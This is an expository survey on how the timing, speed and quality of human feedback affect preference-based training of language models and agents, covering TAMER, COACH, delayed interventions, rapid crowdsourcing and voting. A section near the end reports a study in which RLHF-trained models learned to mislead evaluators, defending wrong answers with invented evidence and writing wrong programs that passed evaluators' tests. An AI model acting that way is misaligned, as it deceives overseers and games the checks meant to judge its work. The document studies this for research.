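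This is probably the best evidence from human labels that later data adds something beyond quantity. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which gave better replies than the initial model's typical ones without requiring a new policy each week. Comparing this mixture with an equally large one from the first two stages would test the weekly data. To test turnaround, researchers could keep the total fixed and collect the last part in, say, two rounds instead of five.

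Bai and colleagues warn that their group of crowdworkers also changed during the project and probably improved, so the later labels may have been better as well as fresher. They chose workers for the quality of their writing and conversations without filtering them by agreement, and later found that crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Adjusted for guessing, agreement was 26%, close to the 2019 figures. Conversations may be harder to judge than summaries, but the result suggests that collecting labels in weekly rounds doesn't produce high agreement without the training and supervision that Stiennon and colleagues provided.

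The assistant improved despite the low agreement, though the low agreement did allow shortcuts. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. As with the copied summaries, people rewarded an easily visible sign of accuracy, but here no continuous loop was waiting for their answers.

As the assistant improved, its replies became harder to rank. The final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices in 74% of comparisons on the initial model, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the weekly data. A labeling pace that suits an early policy may therefore be too fast for a better one. Reinforcement learning also made the replies less varied, so the team collected labels on several versions of the policy at once.

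### Recent projects with real labelers

Later projects have mostly continued to collect feedback in batches. For game-like tasks, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of collecting human feedback and retraining an agent to build towers. It leaves open how best to alternate between training and interaction. According to Lambert, the first weeks of a typical contract with a labeling company are for settling the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. A continuous loop would have trained on that data before the buyer could discard it.

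*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models in production whose developers repeatedly retrained a reward model with new batches of labels. Each time, the reward model got better at predicting the choices in the new batch, while its accuracy on earlier batches stayed about the same or rose slightly. The new labels therefore added information that the old ones lacked, without contradicting them. This supports collecting labels repeatedly and keeping the old ones, though it doesn't show how often a team should collect new ones.

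In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), people annotate a customer-support system's work in or near real time, but the models update weekly. A language model checks the annotations, and people review a sample of them. The weekly schedule leaves time to catch bad labels before training, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' online system often didn't.

Other companies are trying to shorten the whole loop. Rapidata's *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback* describes a game agent trained for 10 million steps with 4,300 human labels. Annotators first practised on seven pairs of clips and received real tasks only after showing a good grasp of the game. Very fast labeling can therefore include some annotator training, although this training was much briefer than in Stiennon and colleagues' project.

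Rapidata gets its speed from a different group of labelers. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, users of apps such as Candy Crush or Duolingo can spend a few seconds giving feedback instead of watching an advertisement. Such a service differs from a traditional contractor in who judges, how long they spend and how much training they get, as well as in turnaround. To isolate the effect of turnaround, a developer could use the same group of people for two otherwise identical training runs and delay the labels in one.

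## Studies of people training robots and game agents live

Years before anyone trained language models on preference labels, researchers had people watch a robot or game character and give feedback while it acted. The feedback arrives within seconds and can change the agent's behavior immediately, so these studies come close to a training loop with no turnaround time. The agents are far simpler than language models, but the trainers are real people. The studies also raise the question of whether people's feedback means the same thing after the agent has improved, which researchers can't answer with simulated labelers.

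### Matching a late signal to an action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The trainer presses one key to praise the agent and another to criticize it. At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has sent a signal since the last step. If not, it learns nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or finished.
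2. It divides any signal among its recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one.
3. It compares the signal with the one its model predicted for those actions, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
4. It takes the action for which the model predicts the most praise.

The agent ignores praise it might earn later, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences. People tend to give more praise than criticism, so an agent that maximizes its total praise may go in circles collecting it instead of finishing the task. Ignoring later praise also avoids this problem, which Knox and Stone call "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

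To divide up a signal, TAMER uses a probability distribution $f$ for the trainer's reaction time. An action that began $t_1$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_2$ seconds before it gets the share

$$c = \int_{t_2}^{t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose an agent takes a new action every 0.4 seconds, and the trainer's praise arrives one second after a good action began. The table shows each action's share of the praise if reaction times are spread evenly over a wide or a narrow window.

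| Action | Began before the signal | Share, window of 0.2 to 1.2 seconds | Share, window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one before the good action | 1.4 seconds | 20% | 0% |
| The good action | 1.0 seconds | 40% | 0% |
| The one after it | 0.6 seconds | 40% | 100% |
| The latest | 0.2 seconds | 0% | 0% |

With the wide window, the good action shares the credit with the actions around it. If the trainer praises the good action repeatedly and the surrounding actions vary, its predicted praise will rise the most. With the narrow window, all the credit goes to the wrong action, and repetition doesn't help if that same action always follows the good one.

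Knox and Stone used the narrow window for Mountain Car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Nineteen people trained agents. On average, their agents did better over the first five attempts than a standard learning algorithm that used the game's own score, and about as well after that. Nine others trained agents to play Tetris, which is slow enough for people to judge each move separately. By the third game, these agents cleared an average of 66 lines. Some automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games.

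*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network that learned from screen images. It applied each feedback signal to the actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, or about 76 actions at 20 actions per second. The system learned from each signal as soon as it arrived and kept it for reuse, because people gave feedback only about once every 25 actions. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and six ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Agents trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time.

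Warnell and colleagues also had eight people train agents using a reaction-time distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, in which nearly all reactions come within two seconds. These agents did worse than those trained with the wide window, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell and so gave feedback two to four seconds after the throw that mattered. The distribution gives less than 2% of the credit to actions that old. The experiment changed only what the system assumed about the delay, so it doesn't show whether faster feedback would have been better or worse.

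### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

TAMER's model treats praise as a fixed property of an action in a given situation. Knox and Stone already suspected this was wrong and that trainers would expect more as the agent improved.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Workers rated every step on a scale from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise). The experimenters had scripted the dog's behavior in advance. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that crossed the forbidden squares, some saw a dog that took a safe but slow route, and some saw a good dog that took the fastest safe route. In the third and last round, all workers saw the same safe but slow route.

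| Behavior in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same first step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog seemed to improve | +9.8 |
| Slow but safe, so nothing changed | −18.3 |
| Good, so the dog seemed to get worse | −10.8 |

Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but the trainers might just have been tired. Tiredness can't explain why one group praised the same steps that the other groups criticized.

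MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people rate an action by how much it improves on the agent's usual behavior. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average value of what the agent currently does there. Suppose crossing the forbidden squares is worth 0, the slow route 5 and the fast route 10. The feedback on each route then depends on the dog's habits:

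| What the dog usually does | Feedback on crossing | Feedback on the slow route | Feedback on the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the squares | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the slow route | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the fast route | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A dog might start by crossing the squares, then try the slow route and earn +5. The trainer stops praising this route once it becomes routine. Then the dog discovers the fast route and earns +5 again. A system that treats these signals as fixed rewards records +5 for both routes and has no reason to prefer the fast one. If it treats them as improvements, it can infer that the fast route is 5 better than the slow route, which was itself 5 better than crossing the squares. The first +5 was right when the trainer gave it, but it now overstates what the trainer thinks of the slow route.

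The experiment supports this account only in part. A dog that always takes the slow route isn't improving or getting worse, so its rating should have been about zero, but workers rated it −18.3. They may have been punishing it for ignoring two rounds of criticism. People seem to judge against a moving standard, but that standard may be the progress they expect rather than the agent's current behavior.

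### Learning from improvement signals

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around the advantage. It has no model of the trainer. Each signal $f$ directly changes the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $a$ is the action the agent took a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for reaction time. Praise always makes the action more likely, and silence leaves the policy alone.

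With TAMER, praising a behavior can make the robot stop doing it. In a demonstration, a trainer taught a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball by pressing the praise button many times in quick succession. The trainer also taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer praised it once, and it drove off. The single press was much weaker than the praise the model had predicted, so it lowered the estimate for staying still. For example, if the model predicts 5 for staying and 4 for driving, a signal of 1 could lower the estimate for staying to 3, below the estimate for driving.

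The robot learned all five behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned three, and it tended to forget old behaviors while learning new ones. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and used feedback strategies suited to it.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid world, where a program gave the feedback. When the feedback followed the advantage formula, which COACH was designed for, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts. When the feedback was a fixed score for each action, which TAMER was designed for, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The TAMER they tested was a simplified version that added up signals instead of correcting its predictions, so the 29% figure may not apply to the original.

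*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and tested it in Minecraft. Two of the researchers acted as trainers and slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. With fewer than 100 feedback signals over 10 to 15 minutes, the agent learned to walk to a gold block or to patrol the edge of a room. Most of the early feedback was criticism, and by the end of the patrol task the trainers had almost stopped giving feedback. An agent trained with Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but its patrols often stopped, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

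### Mixing old and new feedback

Arumugam and colleagues' agent also stored its feedback and trained on it repeatedly. They weighted each stored action by its importance ratio, which corrects for changes in how often the agent's policy takes that action, but not for any change in what the trainer's praise meant. The patrolling agent sometimes cut across the room late in training, and the researchers attributed this to updates from stored feedback. They didn't test whether outdated praise was the cause.

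Such feedback becomes misleading when signals from different periods are combined, such as a +5 from one row of the table of routes and a +5 from another. Each row ranks the routes correctly, so a complete set of signals from any one period, however old, would teach the dog to take the fast route. Similarly, COACH's update still points in the right direction on average if the trainer's standard shifts the feedback for every action in a situation by the same amount. A system that learns from absolute judgments could therefore record when each one was made and compare only those from the same period.

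Another option is to collect feedback that describes the action without comparing it to the agent's usual behavior. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on corrections such as "more to the left", which stay true however the policy changes. The agents needed about a fifth as many corrections as good-or-bad scores to get the same speedup in learning a billiards game, and almost a tenth as many in robot navigation. A program supplied the feedback in both comparisons, so they don't show whether people's corrections are equally consistent.

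### When people step in late

In another kind of live training, a person supervises the agent and takes control when it makes a mistake, and the agent learns to imitate what the person does. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies what happens when the person steps in late. If the person takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to swerve away from trees but not to stay on the path.

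In one study, human experts supervised simulated cars. Some interventions came late because the expert was slow to react, and others because the expert waited to see whether the car would recover. After each intervention, the expert rated the delay on a four-point scale, from stepping in at a minor mistake to being too late to prevent a crash. The system then compared stretches of driving, on the assumption that a stretch leading to an intervention was worse than one the expert had let pass under an equally strict or stricter standard. It learned from these comparisons which moments to avoid, including moments well before the expert took over.

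On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for cars that only imitated the experts. Part of the gain came from extra unsupervised drives, without which the failure rate was 50%. The rate was 58% when the researchers replaced the experts' own delay ratings with rough preset ones. The feedback was therefore more useful when its delay was known. The benefit was smaller in other traffic, with rates of 40% and 45% at an intersection.

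In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues varied the delay while a simulated humanoid learned to move, with a program playing the expert. With the same amount of expert data, the average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. This is direct evidence that delay can harm what an agent learns, although the program produced longer delays by tolerating more error before it stepped in, so the agent also saw demonstrations from worse situations. Late labels on a stored answer are different, because the answer is the same whenever someone judges it.

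### How far this applies to written answers

A preference label for written answers is stored with the outputs it compares, so it is clear what the label refers to even if it arrives two weeks later. The label doesn't show which sentence of a long answer decided the choice, but collecting it sooner wouldn't fix that.

Comparisons also remove the simplest kind of shift in standards. In the table of routes, the fast route scores 5 more than the slow one in every row, so a person who sees both will choose the fast one whatever the dog usually does. Old comparisons should therefore keep their meaning better than old ratings, which drifted in Ziegler and colleagues' early system.

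Comparison labels can still go out of date if people change what they care about. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for brevity, and answer B scores 6 and 9. A labeler who is used to frequent errors might give accuracy 80% of the weight and prefer A, by 7.4 to 6.6. Once errors are rare, the same person might weight the two equally and prefer B, by 7.5 to 6.5. The old label would then favor the wrong answer, even though it was correct when the person gave it.

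It is unclear how often this happens. The trained labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' project kept roughly the same preference between two fixed sources of summaries throughout, which suggests that large shifts aren't inevitable. But that check could miss changes that cancel out across many summaries. A developer could look for such changes by mixing some previously labeled pairs into each new batch and counting how many choices have reversed.

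The work on late interventions probably applies most directly to AI agents that carry out long tasks under supervision. If a person stops a coding agent an hour after it misunderstood the request, the correction may teach it to repair the resulting code but not to check the request first. To teach it to check, the person would have to notice the mistake sooner or mark where it began, even if the correction reached the training system within seconds.

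## Studies of how judging speed affects label quality

A labeling service that returns answers sooner may give labelers less time per item, check the labels less before training, or use different labelers. Any of these could change the labels, and each needs a separate test.

Many people can work in parallel, so feedback can arrive quickly without anyone rushing, but turnaround can't be shorter than the time one judgement takes. Rapidata advertises rankings within eight seconds, which leaves each person at most eight seconds to look, enough to read about 33 words at 250 words a minute.

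*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. A continuous training loop could have used some of these judgements before vetting removed them, as with the careless workers' labels in Ziegler and colleagues' online experiment.

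### Why hurried choices are less consistent

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favors one option. In the version used in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), the person first spends a fixed time taking in the question. After a further $t$ seconds, the evidence is

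$$E(t) = u\,t + B(t)$$

where $u$ is how much better the first option is in that person's view and $B(t)$ is random noise. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches $+a$ and the second if it reaches $-a$. A cautious person has a high barrier $a$. The chance of picking the first option and the average decision time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar t = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

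where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 for large positive values. The table works this out for a fairly clear preference ($u = 0.5$) and a weak one ($u = 0.1$).

| Barrier | Clear preference: picks the favorite | Clear preference: decision time | Weak preference: picks the favorite | Weak preference: decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 seconds | 55% | 1.0 seconds |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 seconds | 60% | 3.9 seconds |
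| 3 | 95% | 5.4 seconds | 65% | 8.7 seconds |

For long texts, deciding faster saves little time. Suppose a labeler needs 20 seconds to read two answers and clearly prefers one. Lowering the decision barrier from 3 to 1 cuts the total time by only 18%, but it also lowers the chance that the labeler chooses the preferred answer from 95% to 73%. To go much faster, the labeler has to skip some of the text.

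The formula for $P$ is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of $2au$, so a reward model trained on hurried labels learns the same ranking with smaller gaps between scores. In the clear case, lowering the barrier from 3 to 1 shrinks the gap from three points to one. Cutting every gap to a third has the same effect on the policy as tripling the KL penalty, so in this model hurried labels make the policy learn less but don't change the direction in which it learns.

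That result holds only if the evidence favors the better answer from the start. An answer that reads well but has a serious error in its last paragraph may look better until the reader reaches the error. If the evidence a labeler looks at favors the worse answer with a strength of 0.2, a hasty judge with a barrier of 1 picks the better answer 40% of the time, and a cautious judge with a barrier of 3 only 23%. Extra time helps when people use it to look at something new, such as the rest of the answer or its sources.

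### Response times as data

If people decide faster when they have a stronger preference, their decision times provide information that their choices alone do not. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* derives a simple estimate of preference strength from the drift-diffusion model. If each choice is recorded as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals $u/a$, where $u$ is the difference in utility between the two options and $a$ is the decision threshold.

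Suppose all 20 answers favor the first option in each of two comparisons, but decisions average two seconds in one comparison and six in the other. The estimated preference strength is 0.5 for the quick comparison and 0.17 for the slow one, which suggests the preference in the quick comparison is three times as strong. Decision times add the most information when choices are this one-sided, and little when they are evenly split.

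The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three existing datasets of choices and response times, then simulated those people answering questions under a time budget. A learner that used both choices and times found the best option more reliably than one that used choices alone. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the results don't show how well the method works with people whose behavior departs from it.

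Response times could also help when labelers disagree. Suppose 60% of labelers slightly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. Most labels may favor short answers even though the average preference favors long ones. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can recover the group's average preference without identifying who gave which label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times, to adapt a model to kinds of people it hasn't seen before. The paper proves that this can't be done in general from choices alone.

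Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, although doing so would take little effort. Interpreting the times is harder, because a long pause may mean a close decision, a long answer or a phone call. According to the 2024 work, its method needs reliable times, which are difficult to get from crowdworkers whose attention varies. A tight deadline would also erase much of the signal, because easy and hard comparisons would both end when time ran out.

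### What labelers do without a deadline

People skip text even when nobody hurries them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies from Bai and colleagues' dataset, with three people judging each pair. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, which showed the researchers where they looked and for how long.

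Participants rarely skipped the beginning of a reply but skipped more and more words toward the end, especially in the reply they rejected. They often seem to have decided partway through. This fits a bias Lambert warns about, in which the beginning of an answer influences the preference too much. Such labels give a policy a weaker training signal for getting the ends of its replies right.

Pairs of participants who disagreed had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than pairs who agreed (315). Close comparisons could explain this difference, since in the drift-diffusion model they cause both long decisions and disagreement. The same pattern would appear even if giving people more time always helped, so it doesn't show that faster reading improves labels. Participants who returned to a text they had already read were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and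 forth between the two replies were more likely to disagree. The proportion of words they read made no clear difference to agreement.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, also found no meaningful link between speed and agreement. Three native speakers of Setswana labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in eight batches. Over time, two of them began giving the same label many times in a row, possibly because they were paying less attention. Agreement depended much more on how close together in time they labeled the same tweet. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.98 for tweets they labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart.

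A service that sends each item to many people at once might get high agreement even when the labels are inaccurate, because people who work at the same time may be equally fresh, have the same recent examples in mind, or be talking to one another.

People label somewhat inconsistently however long they take. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed preference and each label matched it 80% of the time, two labels would agree in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of cases. Even an unhurried label may therefore be a fairly noisy record of what a person prefers.

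### Rapid crowdsourcing

Finding someone to do a small job can take longer than the job itself. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about half a cent to one cent a minute to stay available while they did other things, then called them back with a pop-up message and a chime. After waits of under ten minutes, about half returned within two seconds. After ten-minute waits, a three-cent bonus for returning promptly raised the share returning within two seconds from 25% to 61%.

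In one of the team's applications, workers voted on which of two pictures was better, and five votes came back in five to seven seconds. The team saved time by keeping workers on standby, and the workers could still look at the pictures for as long as they needed.

Bernstein and colleagues then tried to speed up judgement in a task where workers looked for the best photograph in a ten-second video. When a third of the workers had lingered on the same quarter of the video for two seconds, the system discarded the rest of the video and had everyone search that quarter. This took a median of 11.6 seconds, and study participants rated the resulting photographs 5.8 out of 9 on average. A slower process, in which workers chose frames independently and others voted on three of them, took 41.9 seconds and scored 6.6. A professional photographer's choices scored 6.4. Ratings varied too much for firm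 conclusions, but the researchers noticed that the fast system sometimes settled on a section before workers had looked around properly. They also report that short time limits had made workers stressed and led to poor results, though they give no figures.

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers ten images per second, a speed that made mistakes inevitable. Workers pressed a key when they saw, for example, a dog, but they reacted about 0.4 seconds late, when other images were already on the screen. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so only the dog image consistently came just before the key presses. The researchers could therefore identify it by combining five workers' key presses.

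| Task | Usual time per item | Rapid time per item | Saving in total work | Found at usual pace | Found at rapid pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 9-fold | 99% | 94% |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 11-fold | 89% | 74% |
| Positive tweets | 4.3 seconds | 0.25 seconds | 10-fold | 97% | 84% |
| Synonyms | 6.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 6-fold | 94% | 86% |
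| Articles on a given topic | 14.3 seconds | 2 seconds | 11-fold | 94% | 81% |

The savings account for the number of workers, which was three at the usual pace and five at the rapid one, or two for articles. Items selected with the rapid method were about as likely to be correct as those selected at the usual pace, within three percentage points, but people missed more of the items they should have selected. These misses matter little to someone collecting pictures of dogs, who can always find more, but a preference label requires a judgment on a specific pair.

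In the image tasks, 72% of the misses were unusual examples, such as rare breeds of dog. When workers had to react to images that did *not* contain a dog, they found only 31% of them at the same speed. Slowing the stream to half a second per image raised this to 90%, but cut the saving to twofold. People can notice a dog at a glance, but they have to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Checking that an answer contains no false statements is a similar task.

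Time limits can sometimes be useful for text too. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, by Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, reports unexpected benefits from limiting how long crowdworkers had to judge the relevance of documents. A few lines may be enough to judge whether a document is relevant, but usually not whether it is true.

### When voting helps and when it hurts

The usual remedy for unreliable quick labels is to collect several and take the majority. This improves accuracy if each judge is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent. But if the judges share a shortcut that makes the worse answer look better, so that each is right only 40% of the time, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

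| Number of judges | Majority right if each is right 65% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% |
| 5 | 76% | 32% |
| 25 | 94% | 15% |

Real batches probably mix ordinary pairs with pairs where a shortcut misleads judges. Suppose judges are right 76% of the time on 70 ordinary pairs and 40% of the time on 30 misleading ones, for an average accuracy of 65%. Taking the majority of five votes per pair raises the batch's accuracy to 73%, but 25 votes raise it only to 74%, because the ordinary pairs have little room left to improve and the misleading pairs get worse. A developer who knew only the average would expect 94% from 25 votes.

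The case for voting is strongest when people's mistakes are random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models carelessness this way, treating each label as either a careful judgement or a coin flip. If 70% of labels are careful and careful labels are right 80% of the time, 71% of all labels are right, and the majority vote over many labels will usually be right. But hurried people's mistakes aren't random, because they judge by length, formatting, the opening sentence or how confident the answer sounds, and they often look at the same things.

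Agreement statistics can hide a bias that raters share. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's preferences for text and audio and measured reliability, roughly the extent to which ratings reflect differences between items rather than between raters. A single rater's reliability was poor for both, at 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For audio, moderate reliability took three or four raters per item, and reaching good reliability raised the cost about ninefold. But if all the raters preferred the longer answer, their ratings would be highly reliable, and adding raters would only make the bias look more certain.

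Training a reward model works somewhat like voting, because the model learns one pattern from many similar comparisons. This helps explain why Stiennon and colleagues could label most pairs only once. But like voting, it preserves any bias the labellers share. To find such a bias, a developer needs some judgements made in a different way, such as a sample that people label slowly with the sources open. If the slow labels consistently reverse the quick majority on one kind of item, collecting more quick votes on those items will do harm.

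### The same readers with and without a time limit

The clearest evidence on judging time comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,000 words. The timed and untimed tasks drew on the same group of 45 people, who had passed a reading test that 103 others failed. In the timed task, people could read the question at leisure but then had 45 seconds to search the passage and answer. In the untimed task, they read the whole passage and answered 20 questions on it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

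Timed readers chose the correct answer from four options 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Untimed readers agreed with the final answer 91% of the time. Both sets of readers came from the same group of people, so a difference in expertise can't explain the gap. However, the gap overstates the usual effect of a time limit, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that timed readers got wrong. The untimed readers' own answers also helped decide which answer counted as correct. This probably raised their score only slightly, since the majority of three other untimed readers, whose answers didn't count toward the decision, was right 93.5% of the time.

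The time limit hurt accuracy much more on some questions than on others. The researchers included some questions that a quick search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line, and participants got 84% of these right in the same 45 seconds. Participants also improved with practice, from 40% right on the main questions in the first round to 58% in the last, probably because they got better at searching.

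Combining the timed readers' answers by majority vote did little to make up for their not having read the passage. On half of the questions in the final dataset, fewer than three of the five timed readers chose the correct answer. A developer who used five hurried readers per question would have done no better than one who used a single hurried reader, and much worse than one who let a single person read the passage.

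### Convincing mistakes

Trained models can make the time problem worse by producing errors that are harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with questions from Pang and colleagues' dataset and with programming problems. For each question, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For each programming problem, another model of the same size wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

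The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct decisions. The question-answering model had two versions, trained with different rewards.

| | Questions, reward based on untimed human judgements | Questions, reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, reward for passing two simple tests |
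|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for evaluation | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Model's true accuracy | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Outputs people approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs people approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

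Training made the models more convincing without making them noticeably more accurate. The question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and with selective or invented evidence. With the first of these models, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. If every question had been equally misleading, a majority vote of 25 such evaluators would have been right only about 19% of the time.

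The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how a shortcut shared by evaluators can get into training. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers used the two simplest tests available as the reward. The trained model then wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. These programs were also harder to read, which made people rely on tests even more. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training (558 seconds compared with 540) but made more mistakes.

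However, Wen and colleagues' study doesn't measure the effect of judging time. They fixed the time limits at three and ten minutes and applied them to the people evaluating the models, not to the source of the training reward. One of the two question-answering models learned from judgements people made without a time limit, and it misled evaluators at least as badly as the other, so giving the original labelers more time was not enough to prevent the problem. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

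More time might still have helped the evaluators. Those answering questions used their full three minutes, but reading a 4,000-word passage at 250 words a minute takes 16 minutes. They could check a quotation but couldn't be sure what the model had left out. Researchers could measure how much time mattered by giving separate groups 3, 10 and 30 minutes with the same outputs. If extra time reduced evaluators' errors only on the untrained model's outputs, training would have produced mistakes that evaluators miss even with more time.

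### How much time different tasks need

Quick judgments are often good enough when everything that matters is visible at once. People can choose the better-looking of two pictures, spot a common object or recognize a cheerful tweet within seconds. Their remaining mistakes are often random enough to correct by combining a few votes. Unusual cases in these tasks still need a slower check.

The pairs of chatbot replies in de Langis and colleagues' study averaged 356 words including the prompt, which takes about 85 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A service with enough people working in parallel could return such labels in under two minutes. To return them in eight seconds, it would have to show people shorter texts or accept that they were judging only the opening and the layout.

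Judges have to check factual answers and programs as well as read them. Several people can sometimes split the checking, each taking one claim or one part of a program, which shortens turnaround without rushing anyone. An argument is harder to split up when its flaw lies in how its parts fit together.

More time and more votes can't replace missing knowledge on specialist questions. A person who doesn't know which drugs interact dangerously may read two medical answers carefully and still choose the one worded more confidently. Getting fast answers would require keeping experts on standby, and they would cost far more than the half cent a minute that Bernstein and colleagues paid their crowd.

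A developer could send each kind of question to suitable people and let each group take the time it needs. Labels on style would then arrive within seconds, while labels on accuracy would take hours or days. If training didn't wait for the slower labels, the policy would learn to sound right well before it got any feedback on accuracy.

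## Experiments on feedback given before outcomes are known

Giving evaluators more time helps only if the information they need already exists. Someone rating a chatbot's advice on which television to buy can check the advice carefully and still not know how the purchase will turn out, so the rating is partly a forecast. A chatbot can get a higher rating by giving advice that works out better or by making people more optimistic about the advice, and training on the rating rewards both.

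### Judgements as forecasts

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed that people compare two unfinished plans by adding the reward each has earned so far, $R$, to the reward they expect from it later, $V$. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with each score replaced by $R + V$. Suppose plan A has earned 4 points and the judge expects 3 more, while plan B has earned 2 and the judge expects 6 more. The totals are 7 for A and 8 for B, so the judge picks B 73% of the time. A persuasive description that raised the judge's expectation for A from 3 to 5 would reverse those odds without changing either plan. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner using this model can still infer people's goals, whatever those people believe. An ordinary reward model doesn't separate the reward earned so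 far from the reward expected later.

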